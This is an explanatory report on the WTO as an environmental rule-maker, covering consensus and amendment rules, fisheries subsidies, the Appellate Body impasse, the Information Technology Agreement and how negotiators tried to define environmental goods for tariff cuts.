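# The WTO as an environmental rule-maker: fisheries subsidies and environmental goods

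## How the WTO makes rules, and what they can do for the environment

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is an intergovernmental body in Geneva where 166 members negotiate trade rules and settle disputes about them. Most members are states, but a few are customs territories such as Hong Kong. Most of the rules limit what governments may do, for instance by capping tariffs or restricting which subsidies they may pay. Trade lawyers call such a limit a discipline.

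Members have twice tried to use this system for environmental ends. They negotiated for two decades over subsidies that help fleets overfish, and in June 2022 they adopted the Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies (the 2022 Agreement). It took effect on 15 September 2025, but it covers only part of what they set out to write, and it lapses in September 2029 unless members complete it or decide otherwise. The other attempt was the Environmental Goods Agreement, in which a group of members wanted to abolish tariffs on products such as solar panels. Those talks opened in July 2014 and collapsed in December 2016. It seems odd at first that the tariff talks were the ones to fail, since they involved far fewer governments and cutting tariffs is routine for trade negotiators. Part of the explanation is that WTO law treats tariffs and subsidies quite differently.

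The WTO's older environmental role is to rule on whether a government may lawfully restrict imports for an environmental reason when an exporting country complains. In the best-known case, the United States had banned shrimp from countries whose fleets did not protect sea turtles from their nets. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that conservation could justify such a ban, but ruled against the United States because it had treated exporting countries unequally. Such cases continue. TPM Consultants' *October 2026* (2026) reports that members set up a panel in September 2026, at Russia's request, to examine the European Union's charge on the carbon content of certain imports.

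A judge in a WTO dispute can permit or condemn what a government does for the environment, but cannot require a government to protect anything. The 2022 Agreement does create such obligations, because members must stop paying certain subsidies whether or not a trading partner has lost sales. According to the WTO's page *Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies*, it is the first WTO agreement to focus on the environment and only the second multilateral agreement members have reached since the organization began.

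### Consensus, amendment and acceptance

WTO members decide by consensus, which is a weaker condition than unanimity. Under the founding treaty, the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, a decision passes if no member present at the meeting formally objects. A text can therefore pass even if governments that dislike it stay silent or absent, but any member present, whatever its size, can block it without giving a reason. If consensus fails, the treaty provides for a vote, with one vote per member, but members have almost never used this provision.

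Ministers meet at least every two years in a Ministerial Conference, and between those meetings ambassadors exercise the same powers in the General Council. A single objection can undo even a long-standing arrangement. Since 1998 members had kept renewing a promise not to charge customs duties on software downloads and other electronic transmissions. The promise lapsed when they failed to renew it at the conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 (Borlini, 2026, *What the Failed WTO Meeting in Yaoundé Revealed About its Future*). They also could not agree on a programme for reforming the WTO. In October the General Council met for two days but made no decision on either matter (McLoone, 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

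Hardly any government proposes to abolish consensus, but governments disagree about most of the details, as Peter Ungphakorn and Robert Wolfe report in Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) of the reform talks. The European Union wants to hold governments accountable for blocking, and Australia would apply a lighter test to procedural decisions. India and the African Group defend the veto as it stands. The defenders hold the stronger legal position. Naidu (2026) points out in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* that an amendment to the consensus rule takes effect only when every member has accepted it, so any member can block the change. Members could still change how they use the rule without amending the treaty, for example by abstaining more often.

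A new agreement for the whole membership enters the rulebook as an amendment to the founding treaty. Ministers adopt the text and send it to members for acceptance. If they cannot reach consensus within 90 days, a two-thirds majority of members can send it instead. Each government then completes its own domestic procedure and deposits an instrument of acceptance in Geneva. Most new obligations require acceptance by two-thirds of the membership, currently 111 members. Under a footnote in the treaty text, which Britain reprinted in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol amending the Marrakesh Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (2023), one instrument from the European Union counts for all its member states, and so for 27 of the 111.

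When enough members have accepted an agreement for it to take effect, it binds only those members. Each of the others becomes bound only if and when it accepts. A multilateral agreement, which all members negotiate and any of them may join, can therefore be in force for years without binding a large subsidizer.

A plurilateral agreement has only some WTO members as parties from the start, and gives the others neither duties nor rights. Its parties can go ahead by themselves outside the WTO, but they need a consensus of the whole membership, including governments that don't want to join, to add the agreement to the WTO's rulebook. At Yaoundé, that requirement kept out an agreement on investment.

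### Tariffs and the most-favoured-nation rule

Tariffs offer a way round this obstacle. Each member has a schedule that lists products and the highest duty it may charge on each, called the bound tariff. The duty it actually charges, the applied tariff, may be lower.

Customs officers identify products by the Harmonized System (HS), an international list of codes. The first six digits of a code are the same in all countries, and countries may add their own digits after the sixth. Solar panels, for example, have the code 8541.43. Chapter 85 covers electrical machinery, heading 8541 covers semiconductor devices, and the last two digits identify photovoltaic cells in modules or panels.

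Suppose a member has a bound tariff of 10 per cent on solar panels (code 8541.43) but charges 6 per cent. It can raise the tariff to 10 per cent without breaking any rule, but to raise it to 11 per cent it would have to negotiate compensation with the exporters. Under most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment, it must also give every member the best terms it gives any trading partner. If it admits Japanese panels duty-free, it must do the same for panels from China, Brazil and every other member. The main exceptions are free-trade agreements, customs unions and lower tariffs for developing countries. The MFN article is one of the few provisions that can be amended only if every member accepts the change.

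A group of members can thus cut tariffs by writing lower ceilings into their own schedules, without asking the whole membership to approve a new agreement. But outsiders benefit too, since a country that stays out can sell its solar panels duty-free to the group while still taxing imports at home. Groups therefore tend to wait for critical mass, a share of world trade so large that the free riders no longer matter much.

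### When a fuel rebate is a subsidy

The Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures (the SCM Agreement), which dates from the WTO's founding, sets the general rules on subsidies for goods. In the usual case, a measure counts as a subsidy if a government or public body makes a financial contribution that confers a benefit. With few exceptions, the rules apply only if the subsidy is also specific, meaning it favours certain enterprises or industries.

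Suppose a hypothetical country taxes marine diesel at 40 cents a litre and refunds the tax to trawler owners. A trawler that burns 500,000 litres a year saves $200,000. The refund is a financial contribution, even though it isn't a grant, because the definition includes revenue that a government is due and chooses not to collect. The benefit is what the owner saves compared with the normal tax bill. The refund is specific because only fishing vessels qualify.

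Small changes to the facts would change the answer. If the country had no diesel tax, its government would forgo no revenue. If it refunded the tax to every diesel user, the refund would probably fail the specificity test, even though the trawler would burn the same cheap fuel and catch the same fish. The 2022 Agreement uses the same definition, including the specificity test, so it would probably not cover a general diesel refund either.

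Most specific subsidies are lawful. The SCM Agreement bans those that depend on exports or on the use of domestic inputs, and otherwise lets members act only against subsidies that harm their trade interests. If a rebate led boats to catch all the cod in a bay but no foreign producer lost business, no government would have a case. Environmental negotiators therefore needed a test based on the fishing itself.

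They also faced a free-rider problem unrelated to MFN. If one government withdraws its rebate and its trawlers stay in port, fleets that are still subsidized can catch the fish left behind. That is a good reason to include the whole membership in a fisheries deal, whereas a tariff deal can work with only the members that account for most of the trade.

### Special and differential treatment

Most WTO agreements give developing countries exemptions, longer deadlines or lighter paperwork, which the WTO calls special and differential treatment. For example, the 2022 Agreement, as published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, bars disputes until September 2027, two years after its entry into force, over certain subsidies that developing members give for fishing in their own waters.

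Governments mostly decide for themselves whether to call their countries developing. The WTO has no definition, according to one of its explanatory pages, though other members may challenge a government that uses the easier terms for developing countries. Only the least-developed countries form a fixed group, because the United Nations keeps the list. The White House's 2019 *Memorandum on Reforming Developing-Country Status in the World Trade Organization* attacked this arrangement, saying that nearly two-thirds of members could claim special treatment, including Singapore, Qatar and South Korea. In September 2025 China announced that it would give up special treatment in WTO negotiations, but it kept the developing-country label. PBS's *China gives up WTO developing country status in face of U.S. tariffs* quotes a Chinese official insisting that the country "will always be a developing country".

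WTO members declare for themselves whether they are developing countries. The category includes both Singapore and Malawi, so it is a poor basis for deciding who may subsidize a fishing fleet. Negotiators have sometimes added a measurable test. The 2022 Agreement lets developing members report some details of their subsidies less often if they land no more than 0.8 per cent of the world's marine catch. Least-developed members may do so regardless of their catch.

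### Who controls fishing at sea

A coastal state controls fishing in its exclusive economic zone (EEZ), the waters up to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) from its shore. The high seas lie beyond these zones. Vessels of every country may fish there, and the main authority over each vessel is its flag state, the country where it is registered.

Fish swim across these lines, so governments have created regional fisheries management organizations (RFMOs), treaty bodies that manage fishing for certain stocks, such as tuna, or in a certain sea area. Some parts of the high seas have no RFMO.

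Illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing is a broad term from a 2001 plan of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. It covers fishing that breaks a coastal state's laws or the rules of a regional fisheries management organization (RFMO), catches that skippers hide or misreport, and fishing that escapes regulation, such as fishing by a vessel with no nationality. Unregulated fishing does not necessarily break any law.

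A trawler may fly one country's flag, fish in another's waters and run on fuel that a third has paid for. The 2022 Agreement attributes the subsidy to the government that pays it, whatever flag the vessel flies. The coastal state, the flag state or the relevant RFMO, rather than the WTO, determines whether the trawler has engaged in IUU fishing.

### Disputes since 2019

A government that believes another has broken the rules first asks for consultations. If these fail, it can request a panel, usually of three experts. The other side can refuse the first request for a panel but not the second. The panel's report becomes binding unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The WTO cannot impose fines, but if the loser does not comply, it can authorize the winner to raise tariffs on the loser's goods up to a set level.

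Either side may first appeal to the Appellate Body, which should have seven members who sit in threes. This stage has broken down because appointing members takes an ordinary consensus, which the United States has withheld for years. The last member's term ended in November 2020. According to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026), since 11 December 2019 the WTO "no longer guarantees access to a binding, two-tier" resolution of disputes.

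On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused. According to the WTO's meeting summary, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States said the judges had created rights and obligations that the agreements do not contain, and counted 56 examples. A report by Japan's trade ministry, METI, lists older American complaints, including that the judges overran the 90-day deadline for appeals and treated their own rulings as precedent.

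A panel report cannot become binding while an appeal is pending, and with no judges to hear it, an appeal stays pending indefinitely. Diplomats call this appealing into the void. The head of the WTO's legal division put the number of such appeals at 25, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). In one of these cases, a panel ruled in January 2026 that the United States had broken WTO rules with tax credits that rewarded the use of American-made content in clean-energy projects. The United States then appealed to the Appellate Body, whose appointments it blocks (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). Naidu's *Into the Void* (2026) argues that the case shows how the governments loudest in demanding new limits on other countries' subsidies can run prohibited ones themselves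 with few consequences.

The WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a "myth" that the system has stopped functioning. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases since the paralysis began. The WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* counts five disputes in the two years to March 2026 in which members adopted panel reports without an appeal, and eight more that the parties resolved between themselves. Most governments evidently still want rulings. The figures are less reassuring about hard cases, because a government determined to keep a subsidy is likely to appeal.

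In 2020, some members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) as a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body. Participants send appeals in disputes with one another to arbitrators from a standing pool of ten. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, the arrangement reached 62 members and 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. China, Japan and the European Union take part, but the United States does not.

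Complaints under the 2022 Agreement go through this same system. If the European Union brought one against China, the arbitrators would hear any appeal and their decision would be binding. If it won a panel ruling against the United States, the United States could appeal and keep paying the subsidies.

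## The 1996 Information Technology Agreement and the critical-mass model

The clearest success of the critical-mass model is the Information Technology Agreement (ITA), whose participants charge no customs duty on computers, chips, telephones and similar goods. According to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam launches talks to join expanded Information Technology Agreement*, its 83 participants make up half the WTO's membership and account for about 97 per cent of world trade in these products. Governments later copied the ITA's design when they tried to liberalise trade in environmental goods.

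The ITA came out of the WTO's first Ministerial Conference, in Singapore in December 1996. Groups of governments had made tariff deals for single industries before the WTO existed. WTO (2012), a history of the ITA, describes those precedents and a push from the private sector. A year after the conference, the Irish government told its parliament that the agreement had been "driven by industry itself" (Oireachtas, 1997).

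The WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996) names 14 parties, among them the United States, Japan, Korea and the European Communities (now the European Union). Most accounts mention 29 founders because they count the Communities' 15 member states and Liechtenstein separately. Together, the parties accounted for "well over 80 per cent" of world trade in the products. They agreed to cut tariffs only if participants with approximately 90 per cent of the trade had signed up by 1 April 1997. They met this condition, and the WTO's *Agreement on the Implementation of the Ministerial Declaration on Trade* (1997) records 25 approved tariff schedules, covering more than 92 per cent of the trade.

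### From a product list to a zero tariff

The participants first agreed which products to cover. One attachment to the declaration lists HS codes, including heading 8471 for computers and 8542 for integrated circuits. A second describes products in words and covers them whatever their code, because customs services sometimes classify the same device differently. The first attachment also includes chipmaking machines and photovoltaic cells. Many large economies had therefore given up their tariffs on solar panels before the WTO's talks on environmental goods began.

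Each participant then wrote the zero tariffs into its own WTO schedule and phased them in through four equal cuts. A country that charged 8 per cent on memory chips would cut the tariff to 6 per cent in July 1997, 4 per cent at the start of 1998, 2 per cent at the start of 1999 and zero by 1 January 2000. The other participants had to approve each draft schedule by consensus, so no participant could leave out a sensitive product unnoticed.

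Governments outside the group could not veto the agreement, and MFN treatment gave their exporters the same zero tariffs. They could also bring a complaint if a participant later raised a duty, because a member's schedule is a commitment to all WTO members.

### The free-rider calculation

Under these rules a government may do better by staying out. Take an invented country with 15 per cent of the world's electronics exports. If the other producers abolish their tariffs, its exporters earn an extra $10 billion a year. If it abolishes its own tariffs, its protected manufacturers lose $4 billion a year to imports. (These sums leave out what its consumers would save, as trade negotiators tend to do.)

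If the others will go ahead regardless, the country gains $6 billion by joining and $10 billion by staying out, so it stays out. Other large exporters can reason the same way, and if enough of them stay out, there is no deal.

Now suppose the participants will cut tariffs only once they cover 90 per cent of trade. Without this country they cover at most 85 per cent, so if it stays out, nobody cuts tariffs and it gains nothing, while joining is still worth $6 billion. For a small exporter with 2 per cent of trade, and with gains and losses a tenth as large, the threshold makes no difference, because the deal will take effect with or without it.

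| Invented exporter | Gain if it joins | Gain if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of trade, others go ahead regardless | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 15% of trade, 90% threshold | $6 billion | nothing |
| 2% of trade, 90% threshold | $0.6 billion | $1 billion |

So the threshold limits free riding to about a tenth of trade but does not end it. It can also leave two countries each waiting for the other to sign. If each has 8 per cent of trade and everyone else has signed, either could bring coverage to 92 per cent, but each would prefer the other to do it.

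A threshold also has to be believable. A group stuck at 85 per cent might well prefer a deal with some free-riding to no deal, and a holdout that expects the group to give in will keep holding out. The 1996 text was fairly soft on this point, since it allowed participants to consider going ahead if they fell "somewhat short" of 90 per cent. An exporter too large to leave out can also demand exemptions as a condition of joining. Its market share, rather than its WTO membership, gives it something close to a veto.

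The table treats a country's own tariff cuts only as a cost, which is wrong for a country that assembles electronics from imported parts. If a factory imports $60 of components for each phone it exports, a 10 per cent tariff on them costs it $6 per phone, unless customs refunds the duty on exports. Foreign buyers won't pay the difference if they can get a similar phone elsewhere, so the factory's government has a reason to abolish the tariff whatever other governments do. This probably helps explain why small economies keep joining an agreement when they could get most of its benefits without joining. Laos has become the first least-developed country to take part, according to the UN's *From the WTO*.

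### When products outgrow the list

A product list from 1996 soon goes out of date in an industry like electronics. By 2008 the European Union was charging duties of 14 per cent on some flat-panel displays, 13.9 per cent on some television set-top boxes and 6 per cent on some combined printer-scanner-copiers. It argued that new functions took these devices outside its 1996 commitments. A set-top box might now record programmes, for instance, and a computer monitor might also show video from other equipment. In the EU's view, participants who wanted such devices to be duty-free should negotiate to add them to the list.

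The United States, Japan and Taiwan brought a complaint known as *EC – IT Products*. In August 2010 the panel ruled against the European Union on all three groups of products. It started from the wording of the Union's own schedule, asked whether the devices still fitted it, and found that an extra function did not by itself take a device out of a duty-free category. The European Union did not appeal. Business groups had an interest in this reading, and ICC (2016), a statement from the International Chamber of Commerce, holds that technical advances do not turn IT goods into "new" products outside the agreement.

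The ruling benefited improved versions of existing products, but a panel cannot add a product that fits none of the descriptions. Only the participants can add one, and the 1996 declaration requires consensus among them. Any participant can therefore block an update, even though the ITA did not need the consent of the full WTO membership to begin.

Some of the participants eventually got round this by negotiating a second list among themselves. In Nairobi in December 2015, more than 50 members agreed to abolish tariffs on 201 further products, again on condition that participants covered about 90 per cent of the trade, as I-Connect007's *Chinese Taipei, Thailand Confirm Acceptance of Landmark IT Deal* reports. The list includes newer types of chip, satellite-navigation devices and touch screens. The WTO's *Information Technology Agreement* (2016) puts trade in the 201 products at $1.3 trillion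 a year, nearly 10 per cent of world trade in goods, and calls the expansion the organization's first major tariff-cutting deal since 1996.

The $1.3 trillion is the value of the trade that the expansion covers, much of which would have taken place anyway. Growth in electronics exports since 1996 can't all be credited to the ITA either, because computers became much cheaper and the internet spread over the same period. To isolate the effect of a tariff agreement, economists usually start with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. They can then test whether trade in the listed products rose by more than the model predicts after a country joined. This test can mislead, because a government is more likely to join when its electronics industry is already growing quickly. Countries that had to sign the ITA as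 part of joining the WTO, as China did, offer a somewhat better test, although WTO entry changed much else in their economies at the same time.

India joined the original ITA but stayed out of the expansion. In 2017 it began charging duties on mobile phones to encourage companies to make them in India, and the rate soon reached 20 per cent. The European Union, Japan and Taiwan each brought a complaint. India replied that it had never agreed to free trade in products that did not exist when it signed, and that its schedule contained a mistake from when the WTO converted it to newer HS codes. The first argument was weaker for phones than it sounds, because the 1996 list includes radio transmitter-receivers, which is how customs officers then classified mobile phones.

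In April 2023 the panels ruled largely against India. As in the earlier European case, they relied on the member's own tariff schedule. India's schedule promised zero duty on the phones, so the panels did not need to settle what the ITA's negotiators had foreseen. India appealed the rulings won by the European Union and Japan to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members and cannot hear appeals. India and Taiwan repeatedly asked the WTO to postpone a decision on the report in Taiwan's case.

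The participants still press each other outside litigation, through a committee in Geneva. In 2025 its members praised Indonesia for removing tariffs on mobile phones and questioned Egypt about extra duties on them, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led information service. The service also reports that members have begun working out how to classify 22 IT products whose place in the tariff schedules is unclear.

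### Why it worked for electronics

Tariff cuts usually set exporters, who want foreign markets opened, against manufacturers who fear imports. In the 1990s electronics industry, these were often the same companies. A computer maker bought chips in one country and disk drives in another, then sold the finished machines everywhere, so a tariff at any border could raise its costs. Banks, phone companies and other offices bought the products too. Relatively few producers in the founding economies depended on tariffs to survive, and a government that signed the ITA could expect more support than opposition from its industry.

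While the text of the ITA stayed the same, India gained an industry it wanted to protect. Its government wanted to build up handset factories at home, and a tariff on finished phones gave companies a reason to assemble them there.

### Chip tariffs since January 2026

The United States has moved in the same direction on chips. In January 2026 President Donald Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips and products containing them. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows a president to restrict imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department had concluded that the country fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs (Ransdell, 2026, *Initial Section 232 Actions On Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*).

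The tariff is narrow. Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232* sets out two technical bands, one of which covers chips with a memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second and a processing score within a set range. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, describes this as a way to tax AI accelerators but not laptops. Even those accelerators are exempt if they are for large American data centres, research, start-ups or several other uses. A review that could end the data-centre exemption was due on 1 July, but the government had not published it by late August. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a lobby group, estimates that ending the exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year.

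Computers, their parts and chips are on the 1996 list, and the United States bound its tariffs on them at zero. A 25 per cent duty therefore breaks its commitments unless an exception applies. For earlier Section 232 tariffs, the United States relied on the WTO's national-security exception and insisted that each government judges its own security needs. Panels rejected that defence in December 2022, in cases about steel and aluminium, and the United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeals. A complaint about chips would probably have the same outcome.

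The United States has also begun to offer different terms to different suppliers, which MFN treatment is meant to prevent. An agreement with Taiwan links lower chip tariffs to factories that Taiwanese companies build in America and includes $250 billion of direct investment (Okun, 2026, *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*). In September 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that a further chip tariff was being prepared and that companies producing in the United States would not pay it (The Korea Times, 2026, *Lutnick*).

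Most trade in chips has so far escaped heavy duties. When the administration proposed tariffs of up to 35 per cent on 14 economies in November 2026, it exempted chips, servers, personal computers and smartphones, except for an extra charge of up to 10 per cent on technology from China. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t* notes that printers were not exempted, although the 1996 agreement also covers them. Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026) describes the exempted goods from Taiwan and South Korea as crucial to building AI infrastructure. American companies' continued need for these imports seems to protect the goods better than the zero-duty commitment in the American schedule does.

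The ITA continues to attract governments. Viet Nam, which belongs to the original agreement, asked in April 2026 to join the expansion, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Viet Nam submits request to join Expansion of the Information Technology Agreement* (2026). Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam updates preparations for negotiations to join Information Technology Agreement expansion* lists the United States, the European Union and China among the members that welcomed the request. The 35 per cent rate that the United States proposed in November was for Viet Nam.

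## Deciding which products count as environmental goods

The negotiators of the Information Technology Agreement could start from headings that customs services already used for computers and chips. The Harmonized System has no such category for environmental goods, because it sorts products mostly by material and function. A toxic waste incinerator shares a six-digit code with other industrial furnaces, and wind turbine blades fall under miscellaneous engine parts.

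When ministers launched a round of trade talks in Doha, Qatar, in November 2001, they agreed to negotiate lower barriers to "environmental goods and services" but did not define the term. Customs officers can't apply a lower tariff until they know which products qualify. Because members export different products, every proposed definition favoured some of them over others.

### Pollution control and preferable products

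The usual starting point was a definition from the late 1990s by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. It covers goods that "measure, prevent, limit, minimise or correct environmental damage to water, air and soil", along with cleaner technologies. Incinerators, sludge driers and gas analysers clearly qualify. But Steenblik (2005) warns in the OECD paper *Liberalising Trade in "Environmental Goods"* that the wording could in theory cover almost anything, from machines to biodegradable fabrics. New Zealand and Korea nominated chlorine as an environmental good because waterworks use it as a disinfectant.

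Other products cause less pollution than the alternatives, though they do nothing to clean it up or control it. The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, calls them environmentally preferable products. A jute sack is preferable to a plastic one because it rots. According to Down To Earth's *The hunt for new markets*, India wanted the talks to cover jute, coir (coconut fibre) and hand-loomed cloth. The European Union put forward bamboo and unrefined shea butter.

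Whether a product is environmentally preferable depends on what it is compared with. Qatar nominated its natural gas, arguing that a kilowatt-hour from gas releases 35 to 55 per cent less carbon dioxide than one from higher-carbon fossil fuels. That is a fair argument for gas over coal, but not over wind power, which burns no fuel. Efficient appliances raise a similar difficulty. An air conditioner that is among the most efficient today may be ordinary in five years, so a list of such goods needs constant revision.

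The hardest cases are goods that differ only in how they were made. An organically grown tomato may look like any other. Many WTO members distrust tariffs that depend on production methods, partly because the rules require equal treatment of "like" products, and the United States and Korea wanted to keep such distinctions off the list. A few product codes already make them. Certain types of hand-woven carpet have their own code, for example, and an inspector can check the knots for irregularities that a machine would not make.

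The choice of category had large commercial consequences, because developing countries could be net importers or net exporters depending on the definition. The WTO's *Synthesis of Submissions on Environmental Goods* (2005) cites UNCTAD data for 2000 showing that developing countries exported about $50 of environmental goods for every $100 they imported. Their exports and imports of renewable-energy and energy-efficient products were about equal, and they exported $127 of environmentally preferable products for every $100 they imported.

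### Lists, projects and bargains

Most rich members wanted to skip the definition and agree on a list of products. By November 2005 nine members had nominated goods, and the WTO's secretariat compiled 480 entries, more than half of them for managing pollution. Some members wanted a "living list" that they could update as technology changed. The United States suggested a core list of undisputed goods and a complementary list for the rest. China proposed letting developing countries choose products from the common list for smaller cuts or none.

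In April 2007 the list's main supporters narrowed it to 153 products. *WTO Negotiations on Market Access on Environmental Goods* (Ratna, Kallummal and Gurung, 2010) names the nine supporters as Canada, the European Union, Japan, Korea, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United States.

Developing countries objected that the list favoured rich countries' exports. *Comments on CTESS Chair's Report* (2011), by South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, argues that most of the items were high-value manufactures that developed countries make and developing countries import, so developing countries would open their markets and get little access in return. De Melo and Solleder, in *Barriers to Trade in Environmental Goods*, also find that the lists used in negotiations consist mostly of industrial products. They analyse a separate list of preferable products, which they consider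 closer to developing countries' interests.

The list's supporters replied that importers gain too. A town that buys a foreign water-treatment plant ultimately pays the tariff on it, so a lower tariff means cheaper clean water. New Zealand added that over eight years more than 90 per cent of its imports of the preferable products on its own list had come from developing countries, including Bangladesh, Kenya and Zambia. These are good answers for buyers, but less so for a government that hopes to build its own pump or turbine industry behind a tariff. The objection is weaker, however, now that China makes most of the world's solar panels.

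India proposed a different method in June 2005. Each government would appoint a national authority to approve environmental projects, and the goods and services for an approved project would enter on easier terms while the project lasted. If an Indian city built a sewage works, for example, it would pay a lower tariff on imported pumps, while a brewery importing identical pumps would pay the full rate. India argued that this method tied the concession to environmental use, allowed for differences in national standards and could bring in technology along with the equipment.

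Exporters would like India's plan less. A firm that makes pumps wants to know the tariff before it quotes a price, but under the plan the tariff would depend on an official's decision about each project. Governments already waive tariffs for "priority" projects, and Steenblik writes that exporters find these waivers arbitrary and open to political influence.

Argentina tried to combine the two ideas in October 2005. Under its proposal, members would agree on categories of projects and the goods eligible under each, and the tariff cuts would still last only as long as a project. India joined Argentina in a revised version in 2007. According to a WTO meeting record, India defended it as a response to criticism of the earlier proposals, although eligibility still depended on end use.

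Brazil suggested request-and-offer bargaining in 2007, according to ICRIER, an Indian research institute. In this older method, each government asks particular partners to cut tariffs on particular products and offers cuts of its own, so governments don't have to agree on what an environmental good is. This suited Brazil, which had already argued for including ethanol, biodiesel and cars that run on them. A list built around filters and incinerators was likely to leave those products out.

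The chairman of the talks, Manuel Teehankee, reported in July 2008 that every proposal was still under consideration (Teehankee (2008), in *Committee on Trade and Environment in Special Session*). Three years later Third World Network, a campaign group, reported that Mexico, Singapore and Mauritius were working on a hybrid of the list, project and bargaining methods because no single method had consensus. Because the talks covered the whole membership, either side could hold out indefinitely.

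### One code, several uses

Even when governments agree on a product, its customs code may cover many others, a problem trade negotiators call dual use. Pollution engineers use centrifuges to separate waste from liquids, but food companies and hospitals use them too. Steenblik cites an estimate from the mid-1990s that only 10 per cent of centrifuges went to environmental uses.

Suppose a country imports $50 million of centrifuges a year and charges an 8 per cent tariff. Removing the tariff on the whole customs code would lose it $4 million in revenue, $3.6 million of it on machines not used for environmental purposes. Removing it only on the environmental ones would reduce the loss to $400,000, but the customs service would have to find out what each buyer does with the machine.

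The standard tool for splitting a six-digit trade code is the ex-out, a description that covers only some of the products under the code. For years solar cells shared code 8541.40 with light-emitting diodes (LEDs) and other light-sensitive devices. IISD's *How Can a Six-Digit Trade Code Help the Environment?* puts world trade under that code at about $55 billion a year from 2010. To cover only solar cells, a list would therefore use the entry "ex 8541.40, photovoltaic cells". Each country would then add its own digits, for instance 8541.40.10 for solar cells at zero tariff and 8541.40.90 for everything else at the old rate.

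Countries word their national tariffs differently, so they must still negotiate a common description. Solar cells no longer need one, because a 2022 revision of the Harmonized System gave loose cells the code 8541.42 and assembled panels 8541.43, separate from LEDs at 8541.41.

A customs officer can tell a solar panel from an LED by looking at it, but it is harder to tell whether a gas turbine of more than 5,000 kilowatts (code 8411.82) will burn ordinary natural gas or landfill methane that would otherwise escape into the air. The list that Asia-Pacific governments adopted in 2012 (APEC 2012) has several ex-outs for this code. Brunei's covers turbines that generate electricity from landfill gas, Australia's optional one covers turbines that burn natural gas, and Russia's covers turbines of up to 50,000 kilowatts. Only Russia's has a limit that an officer can read off a nameplate, but that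 limit has no obvious connection with the environment.

Under code 8412.90, for engine parts, the American ex-out covers wind turbine blades and hubs, which are easy to recognize. The Russian ex-out for the same code, however, covers parts "only for civil aviation".

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, suggests ex-outs as one way round the problem of end use. They work well when the eligible product looks different from everything else in its code, but a plain pipe doesn't. *Environmental or climate-friendly goods* quotes Emilie Eriksson, who pointed out in the World Customs Organization's magazine in 2022 that a pipe might go into a wastewater plant or somewhere else entirely. A customs officer can't tell which by inspecting the pipe, just as an officer inspecting a computer chip can't tell whether it will train an AI model or run a video game.

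So customs must rely on paperwork at the border and inspection afterwards. The importer declares that the pipe is for a wastewater plant and pays the lower duty. Officials may later check the company's records or visit its warehouse, and charge the unpaid duty if the pipe has gone to an oil refinery. Governments manage this for some products. A 1979 agreement on civil aircraft removed tariffs on aircraft parts, which officers could often identify from a manufacturer's part number, and many tax authorities dye low-tax diesel red or green. But relatively few companies import aircraft parts, whereas pipes and pumps have thousands of buyers. Basing the tariff on declared use also gives importers a reason to lie or bribe officials.

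A recycling plant usually arrives in pieces, which complicates its tariff treatment. To charge one tariff on the whole plant, customs services typically require every shipment to have the same importer or port of entry, or to arrive within a set period, such as six weeks. Otherwise an importer could bring in ordinary machinery piece by piece by declaring it as parts of a plant that never gets built.

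Negotiators can avoid these problems by removing tariffs on everything under a customs code, including goods that will be put to non-environmental uses. An earlier WTO initiative on medicines tended to include an ingredient if more than half of its consumption went into finished medicines. Centrifuges would fail a similar test for environmental goods, because well under half of their use is environmental.

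### The APEC list of 2012

The first negotiated list for cutting tariffs on environmental goods came from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) rather than the WTO. APEC is a forum of 21 economies, including the United States, China, Japan and Russia. At Honolulu in November 2011, its leaders promised to reduce tariffs on environmental goods to 5 per cent or less by the end of 2015, and at Vladivostok in September 2012 they endorsed a list of 54 six-digit product codes. The list runs from solar panels and waste incinerators to bamboo flooring, the only item that APEC's analysts classed as a preferable product. *'Green' products trade gains momentum in APEC* (2012) reported that China had pushed for bicycles and others for honey, but neither made the list.

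The promise required little change from most of the governments that made it. APEC (2012), a brief by the forum's policy analysts, calculates that members' average tariff on the 54 codes was already 2.9 per cent at the end of 2011. The economist de Melo sees the same pattern in the WTO talks, where governments nominated goods on which tariffs were already low, around 3 per cent, and goods that they exported successfully. Most of the APEC list came from earlier work, as 48 of its 54 codes were on the 153-product list.

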